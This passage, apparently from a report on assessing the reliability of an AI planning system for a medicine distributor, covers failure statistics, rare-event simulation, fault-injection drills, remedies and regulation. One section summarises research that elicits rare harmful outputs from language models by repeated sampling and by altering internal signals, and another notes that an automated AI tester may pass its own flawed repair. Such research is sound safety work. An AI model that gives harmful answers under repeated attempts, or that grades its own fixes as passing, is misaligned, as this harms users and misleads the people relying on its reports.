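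Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails when two versions fail together. If the versions are independent, the system fails about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli considered a case in which two versions actually fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Testing for independence directly would take about as long as testing the whole system.

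Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can process them quickly. If a system acts once a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the aircraft standard takes about 1.3 years. The distributor's AI model also acts once a day. If a plan takes five minutes, the distributor could test 30,000 sets of orders in 104 days, or in about ten days with ten requests running at once. But it has only 1,826 real sets, so most would have to be artificial, and somebody would have to check that each plan was usable. The test would leave out internet faults, expired keys and tired dispatchers.

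Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. This is compatible with the older papers, which rule out only claims of very high reliability.

### How Bayesian estimates depend on the prior

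A Bayesian estimate combines test results with a prior, a set of probabilities that expresses what the assessor believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if the assessor starts with almost no beliefs about the system, then after it has run for *t* hours without failure, it has an even chance of running for another *t* hours. An assessor who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, must already believe before the test that the system has even odds of running for very close to a million hours without failure.

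The same is true of the distributor. The table shows three assessors' average estimates of the daily failure probability after different numbers of failure-free windows. The first assessor starts by considering every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the others start with more confidence in the system.

| Estimate before any records | After 365 windows | After 30,000 windows |
|---|---|---|
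| 1 in 2 | 1 in 367 | 1 in 30,002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,365 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,365 | 1 in 40,000 |

After a year, the highest estimate is 28 times the lowest, and the third assessor has learned almost nothing from the records. After 82 years, the estimates differ by only a third. An estimate of "1 in 10,365" after one year mainly reflects the prior, so the assessor should explain where that prior came from.

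A good record with similar systems can justify some confidence, but not much. If a supplier has delivered ten successful systems and the assessor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the next will succeed. That leaves an 8 percent chance that it won't, and the formula assumes that the new system is like the old ones.

Most assessors can't defend an exact prior, but they may be able to say how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of a few broad ranges. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior that fits those statements and reports the least favourable result. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many successful uses an assessor must see to be 99 percent sure that the next 46 will also succeed. An assessor who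 initially treats every failure probability as equally likely needs 4,602, which would take 13 years at one use a day. One who specifies only how much of that prior lies in each of three ranges needs 46,861, which would take 128 years at the same rate.

The conservative method can give results that look absurd. With some choices of ranges, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure. Salako and Muhammad defend this on the grounds that an assessor who has said so little about the system has not excluded the possibility that it is very bad. They also discuss what to do after engineers repair the cause of a failure. Keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more cautious than starting the count again from zero.

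All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. If the distributor runs 1,000 tests on small variations of one Monday's orders, it learns much less than it would from 1,000 different days. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a 2022 paper, found that when tests may be correlated and other evidence is weak, more successes can eventually reduce a conservative assessor's confidence. To the assessor, a long run of successes could mean that the tests were similar and the system is not quite good enough.

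### Learning from near misses

A precursor is an event that could have led to the top event if something else had also gone wrong. An analyst estimates how likely the remaining steps were for each precursor, then adds up the estimates. The US nuclear regulator has analysed events at power plants this way since 1979.

The distributor might find two kinds of precursor in its five-year log.

- On three days, the first provider was down for the whole window and the second produced the plan. If the fault-tree estimate is right that about 8 percent of such days end without a plan, these three count as 0.24 of a failure.
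- The second provider's key was expired for 20 days before anyone noticed. If the first provider is down for one window in 1,000 and planning by hand fails one time in five, those days count as 20 × 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.004 of a failure.

The total is 0.244 failures in 1,826 windows, or one in about 20 years. This estimate is rough because the three outages in five years could easily have been one or seven by chance. Allowing for that variation gives a range from once in 7 years to once in 93. The clean record alone gave a much wider range, from a failure every 20 months to none at all.

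The precision depends on the 8 percent, which comes from a model. Days when the second provider took over show how often the first step happens, but three such days give little evidence of how often the second step follows. A day when both providers failed and the dispatchers finished a plan by hand at 5.50 p.m. would be much more informative. That day alone would count as 0.2 to 0.8 of a failure, depending on whether the cause also affected the dispatchers' tools.

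People also have to notice precursors and record them. Automatic failover can hide them, because nobody at the distributor needs to know that the second provider produced the plan. The planning software should therefore record every switch between providers. Staff may also dismiss a failed attempt as harmless. The unsuccessful router installation at El Dorado on 21 October 2026 might have counted as a precursor of the national ground stop three weeks later if anyone had asked what a successful installation could do to the network.

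### Simulating rare failures

An analyst who can simulate the system can run through far more days than the distributor will ever operate, but plain simulation is slow for rare events. Estimating a probability *p* with a relative error of 10 percent takes about 100/*p* runs, which should produce about 100 failures. For a one-in-a-million event, that is 100 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulation runs needed by making faults more common and then correcting the estimate. Suppose a failure consists of two independent faults occurring together, each with probability 0.001. The analyst simulates each fault with probability 0.1, so both occur in about one run in 100. Each of those runs counts as (0.001/0.1)², or 0.0001, of a failure. If 10,000 runs include 100 failures, the estimated probability is 100 × 0.0001/10,000, or one in a million. About 9,900 runs are enough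 for a relative standard error of 10 percent.

This works only if the analyst makes the right faults more common. Suppose a shared cause also stops both parts once in 10,000 days, and the analyst leaves its probability unchanged. It has a 37 percent chance of never occurring in 10,000 runs. If it never occurs, the estimate will be close to one in a million, about a hundred times too low, and the results will give no sign of the mistake. The analyst can guard against this by dividing the runs among several versions of the simulation, each with different faults made more common. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach, known as umbrella sampling.

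Multilevel splitting suits failures that develop in stages, such as a growing queue in an overloaded cloud service. Suppose the queue has to pass six levels before the service collapses, and the chance of reaching each level from the one before is 0.1.

1. The analyst starts 5,400 runs, and about 540 reach the first level.
2. The analyst discards the rest and copies the survivors until there are 5,400 again.
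3. The copies continue from the first level with new random numbers, and about 540 reach the second.
4. After six stages, the analyst multiplies the six shares of runs that reached the next level.

With 5,400 runs per stage and a 0.1 probability of passing each stage, every stage adds 0.9/(0.1 × 5,400), or 0.00167, to the square of the relative error. Six stages add 0.01, which corresponds to a relative error of 10 percent. This takes 32,400 stage runs instead of 100 million full runs. Real simulations need more stage runs, because the stages are rarely equally likely and copies of the same run resemble each other. Splitting also helps little when a failure has no intermediate levels. For example, a program that wrongly treats a disconnected power supply as healthy produces no partial failures to copy.

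Neither method can find a scenario that is missing from the model. If an analyst had assumed that the generators at Google's London data centre would start whenever power stopped reaching the servers, no number of runs would have produced the October 2026 outage.

### Forecasting rare language-model outputs

A language model's output is usually partly random, so a request that gets a safe answer on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the thousandth. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests when asked once. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74 percent of them harmfully at least once.

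In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast rare, unwanted outputs in a large deployment from a small test. They measured how likely each test request was to produce the unwanted output, even if it hadn't done so in the test, then fitted a line to the ten riskiest requests and extended it to the scale of the deployment.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces a bad output one time in 10^4, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so one time in 10^3. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by a quarter each time the number of requests grows another tenfold, the riskiest of 10,000 requests produces a bad output about one time in 180, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one time in 50.

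Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000.

| Result for the riskiest request | Jones and colleagues' method | A simpler curve fitted to all the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 (a factor of about 50) | 2.4 (a factor of about 250) |
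| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

About 72 percent of the new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and the other 28 percent or so missed by more. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

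The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test, and the requests always came from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but they tested neither that nor what happens when people start asking different things. The distributor could use the method to look for the kinds of order list most likely to produce an unusable plan, but a forecast based on ordinary weeks might fail in an epidemic.

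Other researchers have applied importance sampling and splitting to the same problem. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal signals to make it less safe, sampled its answers, and corrected their estimates for the change. They matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

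Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, used a form of splitting that copies promising half-written answers. For one story prompt, their best-performing versions gave average estimates within about 4 percent of the reference probability of a toxic story, 1.24 in 100,000. But single runs varied by more than the estimate itself, so one run could be badly wrong. The reference value was also uncertain, because about a million plain samples at that rate contain only 13 toxic stories.

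Liu and colleagues' splitting method had a clear advantage when the definition of failure changed. They widened the definition of a toxic story after the runs were complete and reused the same samples. With the widest definition, most versions of splitting gave estimates within about 2 percent, while two methods that had concentrated on the original kind of failure gave estimates about 60 percent too low. An assessor who might later tighten the rules for a usable plan should therefore keep samples that cover more than the current definition of failure.

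Some methods fail by returning an estimate of exactly zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) proposed a scoring rule that can compare these zero estimates with others and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. In their tests on small models, the best method depended on that choice. A hospital that fears missing a dangerous output may reasonably choose a method that tends to overestimate. Most of these techniques need access to a model's internal workings, so the distributor would have to ask its providers to run them.

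### How much evidence survives an update

If a provider changes its model every month, the distributor never has more than about 30 windows with the same version. Thirty successes can't rule out a failure rate of almost 10 percent. Whether the distributor can also count successes with earlier versions depends on what changed.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's winter record should count in summer. In its example, an assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 summer trips without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4 percent confident that the car fails less than once in 1,000 trips. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter trips raises this to 89.9 percent, about as much as 120 more summer trips would. Further winter trips help less and less,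 because they can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

The car's software stayed the same in that example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues left software updates for later work. An update can be worse than a change of season, because a small edit can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can reduce reliability. In August 2025, Anthropic exposed a hidden defect when it removed an old workaround that had been masking it, so eight months of good results with the workaround were no evidence about how the service would perform without it.

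But an update rarely invalidates everything. The assessor can go through the evidence and ask which parts of the system each item depends on.

| Change | Evidence that mostly still applies | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Provider outages, generator tests, manual planning drills | The share of plans that are unusable |
| Provider moves to another data centre | The quality of the model's plans, if the chips and settings are the same | Outage rates and causes shared with the other provider |
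| New planning software at the distributor | Provider outages | Switching between providers, and checks on the plan |
| New dispatchers | Provider outages and the quality of the model's plans | How often planning by hand succeeds |

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, a 2014 paper, proposes recording a version number for each piece of evidence and for everything that went into it. Software can then find the results that depend on anything outdated. For example, if a fault tree uses the results of a pump test and the pump is replaced, the software would flag both the test and the tree.

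In practice, vendors and evaluators often negotiate whether evidence can be reused after a software change. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) drew on interviews with people who certify software and found that the two sides argued over how large a change was and how old the evidence had become. For minor changes, some reused as much evidence as they could. The paper concluded that certification practice at the time was incompatible with frequent releases.

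The distributor can recover some evidence quickly by testing every new model version on the same 1,826 stored sets of orders. If all the plans are usable, the 95 percent bound for ordinary orders returns to 1 in 609 within a week, even if the distributor sends one request at a time. The distributor also needs to know that an update has happened, and a provider may not announce one if only the servers or routing have changed.

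### Reporting a range with its assumptions

The distributor's assessor should set out what each kind of evidence supports, rather than give a single figure such as "once in 20 years", which hides all of this. The table covers only days when nobody has a plan to release.

| Evidence | Range | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Five years without a failure | No more than once in 20 months | Days are independent, and nothing important has changed |
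| Near misses | Once in 7 to 93 years | The log is complete, and 8 percent of the first provider's outages end without a plan |
| Fault tree | Once in 11 to 334 years | The providers share 1 to 30 percent of their outages, and planning by hand usually fails after a shared one |

The assessor should not average these rows, because they are not independent. The 8 percent in the second row comes from the model behind the third, so if that model is wrong, both are wrong. A reasonable summary might read:

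> About once in 20 years, the distributor will probably have no plan to release, but anything from once in 7 years to once in 330 years is plausible. The largest uncertainty is how many outages its two providers share. This estimate leaves out cases where a dispatcher releases an unusable plan, which are probably more common. It should be reviewed if either provider changes its model, cloud supplier or main data centre.

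Littlewood and Strigini recommended that risk assessments include at least sensitivity and worst-case analyses. For the distributor, this means repeating the calculation with each assumption at its least favourable plausible value. The assessor can stop there if the decision stays the same throughout the range, and otherwise knows which assumption to investigate.

It also helps to set a lower limit on the failure probabilities an assessor may claim. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that barred assessors from assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence seemed. The exact limit is a matter of judgement, but under a similar rule an assessor would have questioned the estimate of once in 13,700 years, which came from treating the distributor's two providers as independent.

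## Testing with deliberate faults and choosing remedies

Some figures in the distributor's estimate are guesses, such as the 0.2 probability that the dispatchers fail to plan by hand. An assessor can check some of these guesses by deliberately causing a small outage instead of waiting years for one.

Deliberately causing faults to test a system is called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of AI agents that work in groups, explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Engineers call the practice chaos engineering when they inject faults into systems that customers are using. *ReliabilityBench* traces it to Netflix's "Simian Army", a set of programs that deliberately caused failures.

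### An exercise from start to finish

Suppose the distributor wants to know what happens when its first AI provider stops answering.

1. **Prediction.** The team writes down what it expects: if the provider goes silent at 2 p.m., the software will switch to the second provider by 2.05, and a dispatcher will have a usable plan by 2.30. The times matter because "the backup will take over" is too vague to be wrong.
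2. **Scope.** The team uses a copy of the planning software with that day's real orders. The usual software makes the real plan, and the copy can't send anything to the warehouse.
3. **Stop condition.** The exercise ends at once if the real plan is late or a test plan appears on a warehouse screen. One named person watches for this and has no other job that afternoon.
4. **Fault.** An engineer blocks traffic from the copy to the first provider. The block should drop requests silently, as an overloaded provider might. If it refused them, the software would learn of the problem immediately, which is an easier test.
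5. **Measurements.** The team records when the software switches and when the plan arrives, then checks the plan. It also confirms from the logs that the requests really failed. Otherwise, a mistyped address in the block could look like a perfect result.
6. **Recovery.** The engineer removes the block, checks that the copy can reach the first provider again and deletes the test plan.

In this invented case, the software switches at 2.30 instead of 2.05 because it makes three attempts and waits ten minutes for each. The second provider's plan puts insulin in an unrefrigerated van because the software never sends that provider the list of refrigerated vans. Testing the second provider with complete data would have revealed neither problem. The team shortens each wait to one minute, makes the software send the list, and repeats the exercise.

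It should block the provider for the real software only after that, and on a quiet day. If there is no plan by 2.45 p.m., the engineer restores the connection and the dispatchers prepare to start by hand before their 3 p.m. deadline. Ticong recommends this kind of test. Staff should be able to finish the task through the backup without requesting new access, rewriting prompts or waiting for engineers.

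One success provides very little information about the failure rate, since it rules out only rates above 95 percent. But a single exercise is enough to find an expired key or a missing list, because these faults cause a failure every time until someone fixes them.

Much of the work is in planning the exercise and repairing the faults it finds. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) describes a system that uses language models for the whole cycle, from setting requirements to correcting the code. That could help a small company, but a model that makes errors about the system being tested may write a bad test and then pass its own repair. A person should still approve the scope and the stop condition.

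### Losing a zone at peak load

The distributor can't switch off a cloud provider's zone, so it has to ask whether the provider has done so, and at what load. If three equally loaded zones are running at 60 percent of capacity, losing one would raise the load on the other two to 90 percent. If they are running at 70 percent, the load on the other two would reach 105 percent, more than they can handle. Passing the test every Sunday morning, when load is low, therefore doesn't show that the provider would pass on a busy Monday afternoon.

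A cautious provider would first move traffic out of a zone gradually at a quiet hour, then repeat this at busier times, stopping if the other zones passed a set load. This gradual test doesn't reproduce the sudden loss of a zone, when requests time out and customers' software repeats them. Replaying recorded peak traffic on separate machines and cutting those machines off is a safer way to test sudden loss. A live test is reasonable only if stopping it would restore the service before anyone came to harm. An overload that sustains itself may continue after the zone returns, so stopping a test at peak load might not restore the service.

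The London outage in October 2026 was an unplanned test of this kind, and Google Cloud published results for individual services. Dataflow, which processes large batches of data, began sending new batch jobs to other zones within about a minute, although a few still went to the failed zone. About 45 percent of instances of Looker, a data-analysis service, stopped responding because its internal messaging could not reconnect to the databases. Restarting the messaging by hand reduced this to 15 percent within about two hours, but trouble in another Google service pushed it back up to 35 percent. A team that stopped measuring after two hours would have recorded a recovery. Google is now expanding its tests of sudden power loss to cover the whole recovery of its virtual machines.

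### Feeding the system stale data

In the distributor's stale-data exercise, an engineer holds van 7's temperature reading at 4°C in a test database while the empty van warms up. The team predicts that the software will treat the van as unrefrigerated once the reading is too old. The engineer then repeats the test, this time giving the old reading a new timestamp every minute.

The measurements should include what people do. A loader who knows about the exercise will probably check the thermometer more carefully than usual, but one who doesn't know might load real insulin. The distributor could use dummy boxes and station a supervisor at the van to end the exercise before the van leaves. Labelling the false readings makes them easier to remove afterwards. Iannillo and colleagues built such labels into their tool for testing AI agents.

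### Switching to generators

A transfer test disconnects the mains, so the controller has to detect the loss, start the generator and switch the building's full load to it before the batteries run out. Starting the generator while the mains stays on proves only that its engine runs.

After the London outage, Google Cloud deliberately cut the active power feed to check that the generators started in time. It reported transfer tests on 20 and 26 October, the second with the site's full critical load and revised emergency procedures. It planned to repeat the tests by 17 November, once both main feeds were back in service, because the October tests covered a different supply arrangement. The list of completed tests gives dates but not how long the generators took to start, which would show how much battery time remained.

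Live electrical work can go wrong even when it is planned. On 10 March 2026, a power contractor carried out planned maintenance for Nebius, a company that rents out computers for AI. According to Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026), the work should have been one controlled event, but it cut power to several racks, and more unannounced interruptions followed over the next few hours. A test run by a contractor carries the same risk, so the customer needs the authority to stop the work after the first surprise.

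Simulation tests the controller's logic more safely and thoroughly than a real transfer does. Each of London's two main feeds could have voltage or not, and its breaker could be open or closed, which makes 16 combinations. The generators should start in the nine where neither feed can supply the site. A program that checks only voltage starts them in four and misses the other five. An engineer could simulate all 16 combinations on a spare controller on a bench in an afternoon, without interrupting power. But a bench test can't reveal a flat starter battery or bad fuel, so the site also needs to test a real transfer. A hospital should run that test when it can move patients off critical equipment or supply the equipment separately.

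### Comparing remedies for the distributor

If 10 percent of each provider's outages are shared, the distributor would have no plan to release about once in 34 years. To compare remedies, suppose a missed day costs $500,000. Suppose also that three in four shared outages leave the dispatchers without their tools, which makes planning by hand impossible, and that the dispatchers fail to produce a plan in one in five of the rest. Their probability of failure after a shared outage is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.8, as in the base calculation.

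| Remedy | Average time between days with no plan | Most it is worth per year | Cost or new risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 years | – | – |
| A third provider with the same shared cause | 34 years | $30 | More keys, contracts and switching rules |
| Practice that halves the dispatchers' own failures | 35 years | $470 | Staff time |
| Reserved capacity that halves all provider outages | 68 years | $7,300 | Payment for capacity that is usually idle |
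| A second provider that shares half as many outages | 68 years | $7,300 | It may make worse plans |
| Independent tools for planning by hand | 136 years | $11,000 | A copied order list may be out of date |
| Independent tools and practice | 272 years | $12,800 | Both of the above |

The third provider reduces the risk by only about 0.2 percent because it helps when both existing providers fail by coincidence, which accounts for almost none of the risk. The independent tools cut the risk to about a quarter because they work after a shared outage. They could be a printed map, mobile phones on a different network from the office, and a laptop that saves the order list at 2 p.m. and needs neither the internet nor a remote login.

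In this model, practice alone does little to reduce the risk, because skilled dispatchers still can't plan without an order list. Once they have independent tools, the same practice halves the remaining risk. The distributor should therefore buy the tools first and then hold drills with the internet disconnected.

The dollar figures are upper limits, since they leave out the cost of each remedy, and they change in proportion to the assumed cost of a missed day. If a missed delivery could kill a dialysis patient, $500,000 is far too low. A higher figure would not change the order of the remedies, but it would make more of them worth buying.

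A second supplier can be in regular use before the first one fails. The payments company Form3 runs on several clouds at once, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Continuous use exposes latent faults sooner. The distributor could get some of this benefit by using its two providers on alternate days. It would then discover an expired key within a day or two, though it would also see more of the weaker provider's mistakes.

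The bank Monzo has gone further towards isolation by building a completely separate backup bank (Neely, 2026, *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*). Such a system can survive a fault that would disable the main one, but engineers have to maintain both, and a backup that rarely carries real work can deteriorate unnoticed. The distributor's laptop follows the same principle at a much lower cost.

None of the remedies in the table protects against a failure of the depot's own internet connection. If that connection fails for a whole planning window on one day in 10,000, and each failure is as likely as a shared outage to disable the dispatchers' tools too, it adds as much risk as all the joint provider outages combined. A mobile connection would be a cheap backup, as long as it doesn't use the same local cables.

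The remedies also don't prevent unusable plans, which are much more common. Under the earlier invented figures, having a loader read the vans' thermometers prevents about 0.7 failures a year, whereas the independent tools prevent about 0.02. One van of warm insulin is less serious than a day without deliveries, but the thermometer check still prevents more damage than the tools if an average unusable plan costs more than $15,000, so it may be worth doing first.

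### Perrow's objection to safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island accident, that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another with little time or slack for anyone to intervene. Safeguards can make both problems worse by adding parts, hiding the system's state and encouraging managers to run it closer to its limits.

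One of his cases was the Fermi reactor near Detroit. Its builders had added metal plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel as a late safety measure. In 1966 one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

On 26 February 2026, a cable that supplied cooling equipment at a Nebius site short-circuited. According to Nebius' *Incident post mortem analysis eu north 1 service disruption* (2026), the battery system's overcurrent protection opened a breaker before the system had finished switching to another supply, which cut power to some of the servers. The breaker may have saved the batteries from damage, but customers lost their machines because the two protective actions happened in the wrong order.

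The best-known reply came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at Berkeley, who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. These "high-reliability organisations", as the researchers called them, were complex and tightly coupled but had few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this to constant training, people checking one another's work, and rewards for reporting mistakes. Authority also moved to whoever knew most about the immediate problem. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could stop flight operations.

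Perrow's supporters can answer that these organisations were unusual. They had generous budgets and practised the same operations every day, and the researchers chose them for their good records. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan documented a long series of near-accidents in American nuclear forces, whose record also looked excellent. However, Perrow gives no rate for the accidents he calls inevitable, so neither a decade without accidents nor a single disaster can settle the dispute.

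An assessor doesn't have to settle it either. Perrow's argument is strongest against safeguards that act automatically on the system they protect, and weaker against a printed map, which can't switch anything off. The assessor can account for the argument in the calculation. The distributor's third provider prevents a missed plan about once in 17,000 years. If the extra switching code causes one more often than that, the remedy makes the distributor less safe, and no programmer could promise that it won't. The Berkeley research supports spending on drills and letting any dispatcher order planning by hand, but a distributor that practises twice a year should not expect the results seen on aircraft carriers.

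### What regulators require of suppliers

Britain's strictest resilience rules for cloud suppliers apply to those its financial system depends on, which the Treasury designates as critical third parties. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, which came under supervision on 13 July 2026. In November, the Treasury added Form3, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline and Broadridge.

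The rules published by the Bank of England (2024) cover much of what an assessor would want.

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Submit an interim self-assessment | Three months after designation, then a full one every year |
| Map the people, suppliers and technology behind each critical service | 12 months, then regular updates |
| Rehearse the response to an incident with a representative sample of customers | 12 months, then at least every two years |
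| Test severe but plausible scenarios against a set limit on disruption | Regularly |
| Report serious incidents to regulators and affected financial firms | As soon as practicable, with a final report on causes and the chance of recurrence |

Suppliers must also share test results with their financial customers. The rules define disruption to include a service that doesn't perform as intended, so a serious run of wrong answers could count as a disruption, just as an outage does.

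The London outage came 14 weeks after Google's designation. Google's interim self-assessment was due a week before the outage, but its first dependency map and joint exercise are not due until July 2027. The map should be informative, because Google described the building as a "third-party facility", according to Reuters' *Europe's financial regulators query Google over cloud outage that hit banks*. The day after the outage, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the European Banking Authority were in contact with Google to gather information, and were not ordering changes. A parliamentary committee asked the British regulators how they had responded and how much harm customers had suffered.

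Banks remain responsible to their customers, and Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) advises them to keep testing their own response to disruption. On 19 October, the day before the outage, a senior FCA official said that firms must stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses.

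The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test their systems, report major incidents and plan how to leave a critical supplier. EU authorities directly oversee 19 designated suppliers. They can demand information, inspect sites and impose financial penalties on suppliers that refuse, but they can only recommend technical changes. The 19 include Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that sells only AI, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Officials expected this to change but gave no date, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* (2 December 2026). Denis Beau of the Bank of France also suggested that regulators might set deadlines for installing security patches.

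The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes AI that serves as a safety component in running electricity, gas, water, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The Act requires such systems to withstand errors and faults, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to do so. If a system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, its provider must report the disruption within two days of learning of it. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for this category, so an assessor should confirm the current date. Separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including testing for systemic risks and reporting serious incidents, have applied since August 2025.

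The distributor gains few rights from these rules, because it is not a financial firm and software that plans van routes is probably not a safety component of road traffic. If it wants test results or prompt incident reports, it has to negotiate for them in its contracts. The British rules are a useful model for the wording, and a provider that already prepares such reports for banks has less reason to refuse.

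### When to accept the work and when to reopen it

Before accepting the distributor's arrangements, the assessor should see the following evidence.

- The dependency table has a date and an owner, and it marks the questions that suppliers refused to answer.
- The prediction for each exercise predates the result. If every prediction came true, the assessor should ask whether the exercises were too easy.
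- The logs show that each injected fault took effect and that the team later removed it.
- Three dispatchers on an ordinary shift have finished a usable plan by 6 p.m. with the internet disconnected.
- The team has recalculated the risk with the least favourable plausible share of common outages, and the distributor has accepted that result in writing.
- Someone who didn't design the safeguards has checked them. Google now plans to have a second team review its generator controllers' code within three months of a site being ready.
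- The distributor has timed how long it takes to stop a bad plan after someone notices it. Thapa and colleagues include this delay, from detection to containment, among their criteria for AI in critical infrastructure.

The assessor shouldn't require every exercise to succeed the first time. A failed exercise followed by a repair and a successful repeat is better evidence than records of several uneventful exercises. But a missing record should delay acceptance, even if everyone remembers that the test went well.

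Acceptance should expire after a year, and some events should reopen the assessment sooner. One is the departure of a dispatcher who can plan by hand, if only two others can, because it changes the arrangement as much as a provider closing would. Others include a failed drill and a safeguard being out of service for longer than the assessment assumed.

So should any day on which both providers are unavailable for the whole window, even if the dispatchers deliver a perfect plan. On the base estimate, such a day has only a 3.6 percent chance of occurring in any year. If one occurs in the first year, the distributor may have been unlucky, or its providers may share more than anyone told the assessor.
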